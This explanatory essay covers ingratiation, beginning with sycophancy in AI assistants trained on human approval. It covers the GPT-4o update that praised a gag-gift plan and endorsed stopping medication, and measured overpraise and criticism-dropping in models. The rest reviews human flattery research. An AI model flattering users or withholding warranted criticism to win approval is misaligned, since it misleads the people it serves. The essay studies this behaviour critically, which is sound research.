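# Ingratiation in AI systems trained on human approval

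## Training on approval and the meaning of ingratiation

Ingratiation is behavior that occurs because it makes another person like whoever performs it. Social psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly as flattery and agreement aimed at people with something to give. It now matters for artificial intelligence because companies train chat assistants partly on the approval of people who rate their answers, and a system trained this way can learn to please people instead of serving them.

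In April 2025, a user showed ChatGPT a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and "viral gold" and suggested investing $30,000 in it. The user's account spread on Reddit and then in the press, including VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists it beside a report that ChatGPT had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) conceded that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic." A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with or praises a user in a situation that calls for correction or qualification.

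### From predicting text to earning approval

An assistant starts out as a base model, which its developers train only to predict text. Training on enormous quantities of writing adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. A base model can continue a business plan or a scathing review of one, but this stage does not teach it to behave as an assistant. Developers teach it that through supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. At OpenAI, these answers come from people or from existing models.

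A rater sees a request with two or more answers and picks the best one, though what "best" means depends a good deal on who is asking. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes three collections of such judgments. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from users of an open platform, who usually compare answers from two different models. Community Alignment drew on annotators in five countries, who chose among four answers at a time.

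People cannot rate every answer a model produces during a long training run, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' choices. For each request and answer, the reward model outputs a number predicting how much raters would like the answer. The number does not distinguish between reasons for liking it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset in which users are mostly right may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

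In the last step, optimization, the assistant writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the raters' choices, but they still push it toward what raters preferred. Together, the rater comparisons and the optimization that follows them are called preference training. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes the resulting utterances as "selected to optimize a model of what outputs human raters prefer."

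An approval-optimized learner is a system trained to raise the ratings it gets from people, or from models standing in for them. Real assistants fit that description only partly. OpenAI's reward signals also cover correctness, safety and the company's written rules for model behavior. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." Because several changes went out at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the buttons contributed.

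### Jones's definition and his tactics

The American psychologist Edward E. Jones set out the standard account of ingratiation in a 1964 book. *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters* (Tulips, 1977) quotes the book's broad definition of ingratiation as social behavior "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target." The target is the person who receives the flattery or agreement. Jones recognized that this definition is far too broad, since people routinely try to be attractive to one another, and reserved the word for strategic behavior "illicitly designed" to influence how a particular person sees one's qualities.

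Ingratiation is illicit because the ingratiator appears to take part in one kind of exchange while pursuing another. Tulips gives the example of a student who tells a tutor that other coursework left little time for an essay. The student seems to be just handing in work, but makes the remark to earn more credit than the essay would get by itself. This part of Jones's account applies fairly well to language models. Someone who submits a business plan wants an assessment, and the reply looks like one. If training favored that sort of reply because raters enjoyed reading it, the user gets something other than the assessment it appears to be.

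Tulips lists three main tactics from the book: flattering the other person, conforming to their opinions, and presenting oneself favorably. Other summaries of Jones add doing favors.

Flattery has the most obvious counterpart in AI systems. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compared the amount of praise in a reply with the amount the user's contribution deserved, given what one would expect of that user. For example, a five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves some enthusiasm, but "Great work!" is too much for an engineer who solves the same sum. By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 overpraised the user, against 29.0% for Qwen3 30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates also varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of its replies on chemistry questions and 41.9% of those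 on moral reasoning, where a user's answer is much more open to interpretation.

Conformity also has a close match in model behavior. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) based their test in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* on Jones's theory. They gave seven models the same posts twice, once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as the user's own message. In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as someone who was "a huge jerk" in college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury toward a conviction. When asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called the conduct highly unethical. When the same text came from the user, the model said it must have been a surprising and potentially intense experience and added that jurors are expected to remain impartial.

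Across 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models left out between 27.7% and 46.3% of their critical judgments when the narrator became the user. They rarely shifted the other way. Only the version about a narrator included a request to comment, so some of the criticism may be missing because nobody explicitly asked for it. The analogy with people is also limited, because a person who conforms has a private opinion and states a different one, whereas the model's "independent" judgment is just what it writes in reply to another prompt.

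The match is looser for self-presentation. Jones, Gergen and Davis found in 1962 that women told to impress an interviewer described themselves more favorably than women told to be accurate. A model can do something similar by claiming to have checked its work carefully, or by sounding more confident than its knowledge supports. But most of this polish is a feature of the answer and tells the reader little about the writer's character. A confident tone is also appropriate when the answer deserves confidence.

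Of the ingratiation tactics Jones described, favors are the hardest to apply to AI assistants. Among people, a favor matters because the giver did not owe it, but an assistant exists to carry out requests. The nearest equivalent is help that goes further than the facts justify. In *FIGS*, a test of sycophancy in long conversations, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) imagine a team lead who wants to complain about a colleague's missed deadline. Drafting a factual complaint about the delay would be ordinary help, but a model that drafts a demand for the colleague's dismissal over one missed deadline has done the user a favor in something like Jones's sense.

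### Motive and selection

In people, whether behavior counts as ingratiation depends on motive. The psychologist Roos Vonk explains in the encyclopedia article *Ingratiation* that helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if the helper hopes to borrow the friend's car afterward, and plain helpfulness if not. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects entries on sycophancy from five dictionaries, and every one mentions self-seeking or some advantage to the flatterer. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), communication research also treats flattery and ingratiation as putting strategic self-interest ahead of accuracy.

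The term "ingratiation" is hard to apply to language models because it implies a motive, and whether they have motives is disputed. A single reply cannot settle the question. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the historical idea of sycophancy "assumes human agency and motivation," and *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes a different word for the models' behavior.

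Human ingratiation, however, involves much less scheming than the dictionaries suggest. Vonk holds that many instances are unconscious and that ingratiators may not notice their own insincerity. After the interviews in the 1962 experiment, the researchers told half the women that they had made a good impression and the other half that they had made a bad one. Women who had tried to impress and were told they had succeeded rated their self-descriptions as more honest than did women who had tried to be accurate and were told they had made a bad impression. Tulips distrusts the method because participants could easily guess which rating the experimenters expected and give it. The finding is suggestive at best, but it fits Vonk's view that people can flatter without knowing it.

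When people flatter, the flattery comes from some goal of theirs, even if they are unaware of it. For a language model's behavior to count as ingratiation, it is enough that the behavior became common because it pleased someone. Suppose a model writes two replies to the gag-gift plan, one that admires its boldness and one that asks who would buy a second stick. If raters choose the admiring reply slightly more often than not over thousands of similar pairs, the reward model will tend to score admiration higher, and optimization will make it more frequent. The raters picked the answers they preferred, and the engineers wanted answers that people would find useful. Nobody intended flattery, and the model need not want to be liked. A waiter whose tips rise after compliments may pick up the habit in much the same way, without deciding to flatter anyone.

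Model flattery still differs from human flattery in who gives the reward. A human flatterer hopes for a reward from the person being flattered, whereas a model was rewarded earlier, in training, mostly by raters the user has never met. The difference is smaller when the ratings come from feedback buttons, because users give those ratings themselves.

Calling a model's behavior ingratiation is therefore a claim about how the behavior arose. One can recognize a sycophantic reply by comparing it with the facts and with what the user needed, but calling it ingratiating also requires evidence that the behavior spread because it won approval. A model might overpraise for other reasons. The text it learned to predict contains plenty of polite enthusiasm, and the example answers it learned to imitate may too.

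### Agreement that the evidence warrants

Users are often right, so agreement alone doesn't show that a model is sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their scheme has separate labels for contested claims and for religious or value-based ones, so that nobody has to judge a moral conviction true or false.

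The team lead example from Pulipaka and colleagues shows how sycophancy differs from a justified change of position. Suppose the user believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that a missed deadline does not establish intent. If the user answers, "I need you to take my side," and the model then calls the delay deliberate, that is sycophancy, because the user has added insistence but no evidence. If the user instead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding work to make the team late, the model should agree, and it would be wrong to keep saying that intent is unproven. In both cases the model may acknowledge the user's frustration, since doing so does not commit it to the user's theory about the colleague.

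A model may also repeat a user's mistake because it lacks the correct information. To rule out this explanation, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral.

Praise is harder to judge than factual agreement because there is no answer key for how much praise a person deserves. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American educators, with more than 30 years of classroom experience, to mark replies that contained excessive praise. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the educators' agreement was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. People recognize excessive praise but disagree about where it begins, so a figure such as 12% or 32% depends partly on whose threshold the measure uses.

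### The question

A common view largely assumes that training on approval produces ingratiation. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* describes sycophancy as a seemingly natural side effect of training on human feedback, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) warns that users' positive feedback can amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt the simple explanation that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. Researchers also disagree about whether the behavior first appears during preference training or before it.

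Training on approval causes ingratiation only if three conditions hold. Raters must favor undeserved praise or agreement, or favor it so regularly when it is deserved that the reward model fails to tell the cases apart. Optimization for that preference must be strong enough to change what the model writes. Finally, the model must flatter people more than it did before this training.

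## Why people fail to notice flattery aimed at themselves

Raters can steer a model away from flattery only if they recognize it, and people are slowest to recognize flattery when it is aimed at them. A user who clicks the thumbs-up button under an answer praising their business plan is rating a compliment to themselves. Social psychologists have compared people who receive a compliment with people who watch them receive it, and the onlookers usually think worse of the person who gave it than the recipients do.

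*Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968) compares the target's opinion of an ingratiator with that of a bystander, who sees the same flattery or agreement directed at someone else. When both judge the same behavior, the ingratiator's conduct cannot explain a disagreement between them.

Later researchers kept this arrangement, in which some participants meet an actor who flatters them and others watch the same episode happen to somebody else. In *Ingratiation*, Roos Vonk writes that observers usually notice the ingratiation quickly, while targets are usually less suspicious, like the flatterer and become more inclined to do the flatterer favors. Observers become suspicious partly because they see that the flatterer depends on the target, but the target can generally see that too.

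Target-blindness is the tendency of a flattered person (the target) to see less ulterior motive in the flattery than a bystander does. Despite the name, the target might notice the flattery and enjoy it anyway. Pointing it out would then help much less than if the target had missed it.

### Four explanations

Vonk's 2002 article *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* examined why people respond so well to being flattered. There are four competing explanations: the praise may seem accurate to them, they may be too distracted to question it, it may put them in a good mood, or they may want to think well of themselves.

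The explanation least embarrassing to the target is that the compliment seems accurate. Most people have a fairly good opinion of themselves, so a compliment seldom strikes them as absurd, and they have no particular reason to look for a motive behind a remark they consider true. A bystander who has never met the target has no such opinion to go on. Believing a compliment may well add to its effect, but it isn't necessary. Vonk ran a series of experiments with college students and found that they generally liked people who complimented them whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, a trade-press report.

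Distraction is a plausible explanation because the target of flattery has to listen, think of a reply and worry about the impression they are making, while a bystander is free to wonder why the speaker is being so nice. If this explanation is right, targets should become more skeptical once they have time to think.

A 2010 experiment by the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta counts against the idea that people miss flattery because they are busy keeping up a conversation. The researchers showed 55 students a direct mailing from a retail store that lavishly praised the recipient. Although the store obviously wanted customers, the students rated it more highly after reading the message, according to Medical Economics, both when they had little time to think and when they were asked again a few days later. They had no conversation to keep up, and by the second rating they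 had had plenty of time to reconsider. Distraction may still matter face to face, but flattery evidently works without it.

Mood is harder to rule out, because praise cheers people up and cheerful people may judge those around them more kindly. Vonk thought that mood probably contributed, along with self-esteem and the wish to like people who pay compliments. But a leaflet is unlikely to improve anyone's mood for several days, so mood does not easily explain the delayed ratings.

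The explanation with the most direct support is that people want to think well of themselves, which psychologists call the self-enhancement motive. If people welcome flattery because it satisfies this wish, then satisfying the wish in another way should make flattery less effective. Chan and Sengupta tested this by having some students criticize themselves and others reflect on their own good qualities. The store's praise worked better on the students who had criticized themselves and less well on those who had affirmed themselves. Mood could explain part of this result, since listing one's faults is also unpleasant. But self-enhancement explains more easily than the other accounts why flattery works better on its targets than on bystanders. A compliment to someone else doesn't improve a bystander's opinion of themselves, so the bystander has no stake in believing it.

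Vonk also settles on self-enhancement as the motive. Targets are happy to receive flattery because it helps them see themselves favorably, so they have little reason to examine it. This explains both their liking for the flatterer and their lack of suspicion, but not how much suspicion would help if they had any.

### Flattery that people see through

Most people think they are fairly good at telling sincere compliments from manipulative ones, according to a Scientific American article on Chan and Sengupta's research. Even if they are right, this skill may not protect them much from flattery.

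Chan and Sengupta distinguished two attitudes toward the same flatterer. The implicit attitude is the immediate reaction, and the explicit attitude is the considered judgment, which takes into account that a store has something to sell. When the flatterer's motive was obvious, the explicit attitude became less favorable, but the implicit one stayed favorable. The American Marketing Association's *Even phony flattery helps close deals* adds that the implicit attitude had more influential consequences. A customer can therefore sincerely dismiss a compliment and still be slightly more likely to return to the shop.

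A more recent laboratory experiment distinguished more directly between recognizing flattery and enjoying it. In *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), participants received sincere praise, flattery or a control message from an on-screen face. They recognized the flattery, rating it as more like flattery than either of the other messages and as less reliable than sincere praise. Yet they reported feeling happier after flattery than after the control message, and they liked the face that flattered them more than the face that gave the control message.

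Sincere praise produced more happiness and liking than flattery did, so recognizing flattery has some effect. The size of that effect seems to depend on the person, since participants with a stronger tendency to seek praise differed less in how much they liked the sincere face and the flattering one (a correlation of −0.42).

These results suggest that "failing to notice" describes only part of target-blindness. People can identify flattery when a researcher asks them to look for it, but in ordinary life nobody asks them to. Even when they do identify it, they value it less than sincere praise but still give it some weight. A rater who recognizes that an answer is flattering them may still prefer it to a neutral one.

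### When the flatterer is a computer

If people missed flattery aimed at themselves mainly because they misjudged another person's motives, flattery from a machine without motives should have no effect. Fogg and Nass (1997) tested this in *Silicon sycophants* by having 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer that displayed sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback.

In an experiment by Fogg and Nass, people in the flattery group knew that the computer's compliments had nothing to do with their performance. They still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and the computer than people who got generic feedback. They responded much like people who believed the praise was sincere. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers has broadly the same effects as flattery from people. But all the feedback in their experiment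 came from a computer, so the comparison with human flatterers relies on earlier research.

*Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a study of simulated classmates, reviews several other studies with similar results. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass reported that people who received flattery from a computer performed better and liked the computer more than people who received criticism or no feedback. Lee found that flattery improved people's overall impression of a computer and their evaluation of its performance. Johnson and Gardner found that people reacted to a computer's flattery much as they would to a person's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers. This restriction is odd, since one might expect experience to make people more resistant. Perhaps experienced users treat the computer more as a partner and less as a curiosity, but this result alone does not establish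 that.

The computer experiments help apply the psychology to chat assistants, because they show that people can enjoy flattery without believing it comes from a mind. Flattery from an assistant can probably have a stronger effect than these experiments found, since an assistant can praise particular details of what the user has just written.

### How large the effect is

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), the largest synthesis of the older research, is a meta-analysis that estimates average effects across many experiments and field studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much others liked the ingratiator. The effect also varied with how transparent the ingratiation was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

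*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an annotated guide to research on careers, has a table of Gordon's averages from 69 studies. Each average is a Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

| Tactic | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the target's opinions | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 |
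| A combination, or a tactic of the ingratiator's choice | 0.10 |
| Doing favors | 0.05 |

Flattery ranks first, but 0.31 is not a large effect. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received flattery would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the difference between any two raters would still come from other things.

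The average for self-presentation combines opposite effects. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologizing for a poor performance 0.59, whereas self-promotion had a slightly negative effect (−0.17). People seem to like being praised much more than hearing speakers praise themselves.

Ingratiation worked less well when the target noticed it, though *Political Skills which Increase Income* adds that people generally still appreciated it. This is consistent with Chan and Sengupta's two attitudes. The target's awareness may also explain why Gordon found much larger effects in laboratory studies than in real settings, where the average effect was below zero. Coworkers who have known each other for years may be harder to fool than strangers in a laboratory. In a discussion below the guide, its author notes that the setting was no longer a significant predictor once Gordon's analysis accounted for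 how transparent the ingratiation was.

Some workplace evidence is more encouraging for flatterers. Higgins, Judge and Ferris reviewed 23 studies in 2003 and found a correlation of 0.23 between ingratiation and success at work. It was higher in laboratory studies (0.33) than in field studies (0.21). Field correlations can mislead, since employees who already get on well with a supervisor may find it easier to pay compliments. The safest reading is that flattery usually helps a little with strangers, and that its effect among people who know each other is uncertain.

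The small experiments need particular caution. An experiment that compares two groups needs roughly 165 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. Fogg and Nass had 41 people in three groups, and Chan and Sengupta's leaflet experiment had 55 in all. Experiments this small reach statistical significance only when the measured effect is large, so the effects in published ones tend to be larger than the true effect. Their agreement on the direction of the effect is more informative than the effect size in any one of them.

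### The "autistic conspiracy"

Jones used the term "autistic conspiracy" for an exchange in which neither side looks closely at what is happening. Psychologists of his generation used "autistic" for thinking that follows a person's wishes and loses touch with reality, which is unrelated to autism as people now understand it. A modern version of the phrase would be something like "a conspiracy of wishful thinking."

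As Vonk explains it, the ingratiator wants something and the target enjoys the praise, so both get what they want and feel that they get along very well. Either could spoil this by asking why the compliment came just then, but neither has much reason to ask. None of this requires a deliberate lie or an agreement between them.

Flattery can be hard to notice because the flatterer has come to like the target and no longer shows signs of insincerity. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study of company directors who had talked themselves into liking a fellow director whose favor would help them. It leaves open whether they tricked themselves deliberately or the process was more automatic.

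Users may fail to notice flattery from a chat assistant simply because they have a reason to enjoy the praise and no pressing reason to check it, whether or not the model has a motive of its own. A private chat also lacks a third person who might react with skepticism.

### How onlookers judge people who reward flatterers

At work, a third person usually witnesses the flattery. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) examines what onlookers think of leaders who do favors for people who flatter them. In seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total, onlookers often concluded that such a leader had naively "fallen for flattery."

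In a pilot survey of 105 working professionals in Singapore, 72 had seen a coworker flatter their leader. Of those 72, 39% thought the leader was unaware of the motive, and 39% had seen the leader do the flatterer favors, many of them raises, bonuses or help with a promotion. The survey covered only onlookers' accounts, so a leader who seemed unaware may have understood the motive and still considered the employee good at the job.

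In the first experiment, 181 academics read about a doctoral student who flatters a senior professor at a conference and then asks for help getting a job. The professor agrees in one version and refuses in the other. In the second experiment, 164 people took part in a laboratory contest for a $10 bonus. Each saw a chat transcript in which a fictitious competitor told the experimenter "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips. The experimenter either gave the tips or declined. The table shows the average ratings in both experiments.

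| What participants rated | Favor granted | Favor refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Conference story** | | |
| Professor's naivety (1 to 7) | 2.44 | 1.91 |
| Change in view of professor's competence (−3 to 3) | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Change in view of professor's warmth (−3 to 3) | 1.02 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of academia (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 3.89 |
| **Laboratory contest** | | |
| Experimenter's naivety (1 to 7) | 2.69 | 1.89 |
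| Experimenter's warmth (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.58 |
| Fairness of the lab (1 to 7) | 4.10 | 5.17 |
| Willingness to work with the experimenter again (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.83 |

In both experiments, granting the favor made the leader look more naive and the institution less fair. Naivety scores were still low, and onlookers saw the professor who granted the favor as only slightly more naive than one who refused. Granting the favor also made both leaders seem warmer, and in the laboratory it did not reduce ratings of competence. Rogers and colleagues suggest that the experimenter's tips may have made the experimenter look knowledgeable and decisive. When they compared leaders with non-leaders, both groups looked more naive after rewarding a flatterer, but only the leaders were rated less competent.

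Rogers and colleagues argue that onlookers assume everyone shares their skepticism. Because the flattery is obvious to them, onlookers expect a sensible leader to see through it and refuse the request, and they conclude that a leader who agrees must have missed it. They overlook the possibility that the leader noticed the flattery and granted the favor for another reason. Rogers and colleagues point out that onlookers may conclude the leader was unaware whether or not that is true.

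### Whether bystanders judge more accurately

Target-blindness is a difference between the target's judgment and a bystander's, and it doesn't show which of them is right. Settling that requires knowing the flatterer's motive. In many experiments the researchers know it because they told an actor to flatter, so any suspicious bystander is correct, including one who would suspect every compliment. A fair test of accuracy would include sincere admirers as well as strategic ones and count how often bystanders wrongly accused the sincere.

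Bystanders also have their own interests. In the laboratory contest, the onlookers were competing for the bonus that the tips might help someone else win, so their complaints about fairness were partly about their own chances. Even without money at stake, hearing someone else praised can be unpleasant. In later research, which HKUST (2016) describes, Chan and Sengupta studied shoppers who overheard a salesperson compliment another customer after a purchase. The flattery seemed sincere because there was no sale left to win, yet the shoppers had conflicting feelings. Someone who has just heard a stranger praised for their fashion sense may feel envious, and envy makes it easy to think badly of the salesperson.

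A group's habits also affect how its members judge flattery. In *Sucking-up in Context*, a dissertation on ingratiation in work teams, Kim (2019) imagines two employees who flatter their supervisors equally. Emil's teammates hardly ever flatter theirs, while everyone on Rosaline's team does. Kim argues that Emil's teammates are likely to resent him because he stands out, and that on Rosaline's team an employee who didn't flatter might attract disapproval instead. If this is right, bystanders seem better than the target at noticing flattery partly because they are reacting to someone breaking the group's habits.

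Bystanders have an advantage over the target because the compliment gives them no pleasure, so they lose nothing by asking whether it was deserved. But they may know less about the work, and someone who has never read the business plan can't easily judge whether it deserved the praise.

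## The ingratiator's dilemma: why dependence invites suspicion

An employee gains most by flattering whoever decides on promotions, but that person also has the most reason to wonder why the employee is being so nice. Jones described this problem, which psychologists call the ingratiator's dilemma, in his 1964 book and again in a 1965 *Science* article about agreement as a way of winning favor. James Westphal and Guy Shani, who study company boards, write in *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016) that high-status people are the most attractive people to influence and tend to be the hardest to win over through ingratiation.

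Someone who depends on another person for a favorable decision has a strong motive to please them, but that dependence also gives anyone who knows about it a reason to suspect the compliments. Target-blindness makes this dilemma milder, since people are less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves than of flattery aimed at others. But people with power over others are flattered often, which may make them more alert to it.

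### When people decide to ingratiate

Jones proposed that three things determine whether people will ingratiate themselves: the value of the goal, the perceived chance of success and the perceived legitimacy of the attempt. Tulips illustrates the first two with a man who wants to ask a woman out. The value of the goal depends on how much he wants the date, whether she is the only woman he is interested in and how much a rejection would hurt. His chance of success depends on whether she enjoys compliments or has heard too many. She may also enjoy the compliment without seeing him as a romantic partner.

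Perceived legitimacy is whether the person feels entitled to ingratiate. Most people find ingratiation a little shabby, but they stop worrying about that when the alternative is bad enough. Vonk's article *Ingratiation* gives an example that few would call dishonest in any important sense. Enslaved people acted subserviently and agreed with white authority figures to get less punishing work, hoping that their captors would eventually watch them less closely and they could escape.

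Tulips thinks Jones didn't need legitimacy as a separate factor, because moral discomfort is just another cost to subtract from the value of the goal. That makes the decision easy to write down. Let *y* be the value of the benefit, *z* the harm if the target reacts badly, *c* the discomfort and *q* the chance of success. Ingratiation is then worth trying when *qy* is greater than (1 − *q*)*z* + *c*, which is the same as

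*q* > (*z* + *c*) / (*y* + *z*).

Dependence affects both sides of this inequality, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bad reaction would subtract 4 points and the discomfort 1. An employee who badly needs a promotion, worth 10 points, should try flattery if the chance of success is above 5/14, or about 36%. A colleague for whom the promotion is worth only 2 points should wait for a chance above 5/6, or about 83%. But if the boss knows how much the first employee needs the promotion, and suspicion reduces the chance of success from 50% to 30%, that employee should keep quiet too.

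### How dependence changes judgments and behavior

In *Some conditions affecting the evaluation of a conformist* (1963), Jones, Jones and Gergen tested whether dependence invites suspicion. Onlookers thought less of a person who agreed closely with someone else when that person depended on the other's goodwill than when that person had nothing to gain by agreeing.

In 1998 Vonk described a related reaction, the "slime effect," in which people strongly dislike someone who is pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. A person who is pleasant to a boss may be nice or may want something. If the same person is rude to subordinates, niceness becomes a much less likely explanation. An onlooker who sees only the conversation with the boss has less evidence for telling which explanation is right.

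If dependence makes flattery look suspicious, people who depend on someone should flatter more carefully. A 1969 experiment by Stires and Jones, which Tulips reviews, tested this while keeping dependence constant. In every case, an interviewer's preference would decide whether a participant got a highly paid post as an assistant or a badly paid clerical one. Some participants believed the interviewer knew this, and others believed the interviewer thought a coin toss would decide.

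Participants described themselves more modestly when they thought the interviewer knew about this power. They needed the interviewer's favor equally in both conditions, so the most likely explanation is that they expected an interviewer who knew to be more suspicious. Even with that interviewer, they described themselves more favorably than they had in a neutral measurement beforehand.

Jones, Gergen, Gumpert and Thibaut (1965) put participants in front of an evaluator who was also aware of having power over them. This time the participants knew what the evaluator valued, and they described themselves favorably on those qualities. Tulips regards this as closer to conformity than to boasting, since the participants were fitting themselves to someone else's values. It suggests that an evaluator who announces what they are looking for makes ingratiation easier, even when everyone knows who has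 the power.

In a naval training unit that Jones, Gergen and Jones studied in 1963, how people tried to please each other depended on rank. Junior members who were trying to please a superior described themselves less favorably than a comparison group did, but only on qualities they considered important. The researchers interpreted this as indirect flattery, because a junior who admits to weak leadership implies that the superior is better at it. Senior members who wanted to get along with a junior also became more modest, but mostly about unimportant qualities, which could make them seem approachable without giving up any authority.

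A person who expects to meet the target again has another reason for restraint, because the target may later learn that a boast was false. Gergen and Wishnov found in 1965 that people who expected more contact with a partner presented themselves less favorably than people who did not. But not all modesty comes from such calculations. In an experiment by Tulips, 29 of 84 participants became more modest when trying to ingratiate themselves with an interviewer, though they expected no further meeting. Those 29 had rated the interviewer somewhat more highly at the start than the other 55 had, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

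### Whether powerful people discount praise

The dilemma depends on powerful people seeing through flattery more readily than others do. But power tends to make people more self-satisfied and worse at taking another person's perspective, which are good reasons to expect the opposite. Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) tested the two possibilities against each other in *Poisoned Praise*.

In their first experiment, 121 undergraduates each believed they were working with another student, whom the researchers had invented. Some participants were "bosses" who would evaluate the partner and hand out raffle money and bonus research credits. Others were "subordinates" whom the partner would evaluate, and the rest were equals who would share the rewards. Everyone wrote a short piece on how their personality resembled a cheetah's, an elephant's or a monkey's, and received the same warm praise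 for it.

Participants then rated how far various causes explained the praise. Some causes were external, such as the partner's wish to be liked, and others internal, such as the participant's own creativity. The researchers subtracted the internal score from the external one to measure how much a person discounted the praise. Bosses discounted it more than subordinates or equals did. The more they discounted it, the more they saw the partner as having bad traits, such as being fake. But the effect on these negative ratings was weaker than the effect on discounting, and the overall difference in the ratings among the three groups fell just short of statistical significance.

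A second experiment, with 140 undergraduates, added neutral feedback in which the partner called the piece "fine." Bosses discounted this too, so part of the apparent suspicion of flattery is a general tendency of people in charge to disregard what others tell them. But bosses thought worse of their partner than subordinates did only when the partner had praised them.

Kunstman and colleagues conclude that compliments can backfire, but they compared bosses with subordinates who received the same praise. A boss can think less of a flatterer than a subordinate would and still prefer the flatterer to a partner who only said "fine." They also excluded 38 participants who had guessed that the partner did not exist. These participants were presumably among the more suspicious, so the results may understate how much suspicion there is.

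Another limitation of the design matters a good deal for AI systems. Every boss received praise from a subordinate and every subordinate from a boss, so bosses may have been more suspicious either because they held power themselves or because the person praising them visibly needed something. Kunstman and colleagues recommend varying these two factors separately.

Suspicion doesn't always stop a powerful person from rewarding a flatterer. Rogers and colleagues point out that refusing a direct request is uncomfortable, that praise makes people feel indebted and that high-status people may grant favors to avoid seeming cold. The flatterer is grateful immediately, while others may resent the favor later. In Gordon's meta-analysis, the effect of ingratiation depended partly on whether the target's status was higher than, lower than or equal to the ingratiator's.

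### Ways around the dilemma

A 1973 review by Jones and Camille Wortman listed five conclusions a target might draw from a compliment. If the target decides the speaker is manipulative, the compliment backfires. If the target thinks the speaker praises everyone, or that the occasion called for praise, the compliment has little effect. A speaker who seems to be bending the truth out of kindness gains slightly. Only a compliment that seems sincere brings the full benefit, so the successful methods all make praise or agreement look like an honest judgment.

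One way to avoid suspicion is to disagree now and then. JoVE, a publisher of educational videos, describes ingratiators who agree with a powerful person on important issues and disagree on minor ones. An employee might support the boss's plan to open a second office but object to the color of the carpet. The objection risks little and makes the support look sincere.

Flatterers can also choose what to praise. JoVE recommends specific, moderate praise for qualities that the target wants others to recognize but feels unsure about. A famous surgeon gains little from hearing that they are good at surgery, and wouldn't believe praise for their singing if they know they can't sing. But if the surgeon has just written a first novel and has no idea whether it is any good, they have more reason to want praise for it to be true. Jones and Wortman add that a compliment works better in private than in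 front of a group.

Tactics like these take skill. *When Ingratiation Backfires* (2014) examined interns' performance ratings from supervisors and their political skill, roughly the ability to read and influence people at work. Liu, one of the researchers, told Entrepreneur that interns who ingratiated without this skill received lower ratings. Skilled interns became better liked, but their ratings did not improve. An earlier study had found better ratings for regular employees, who Liu suspected had more political skill than even the skilled interns.

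The most thorough solution is to come to like the other person sincerely, as some company directors talked themselves into doing. Westphal and Shani surveyed 278 directors of large American companies, each of whom was due to meet another director with a say in appointments to a different company's board. The meetings took place in the six months before the nominations. Fradera (2016) explains in *How expert schmoozers trick themselves into liking their target* that the researchers asked the directors several times beforehand how much they were thinking about what they had in common with the other person, and how much about their differences. They also measured compliments, smiles and laughter at the meeting.

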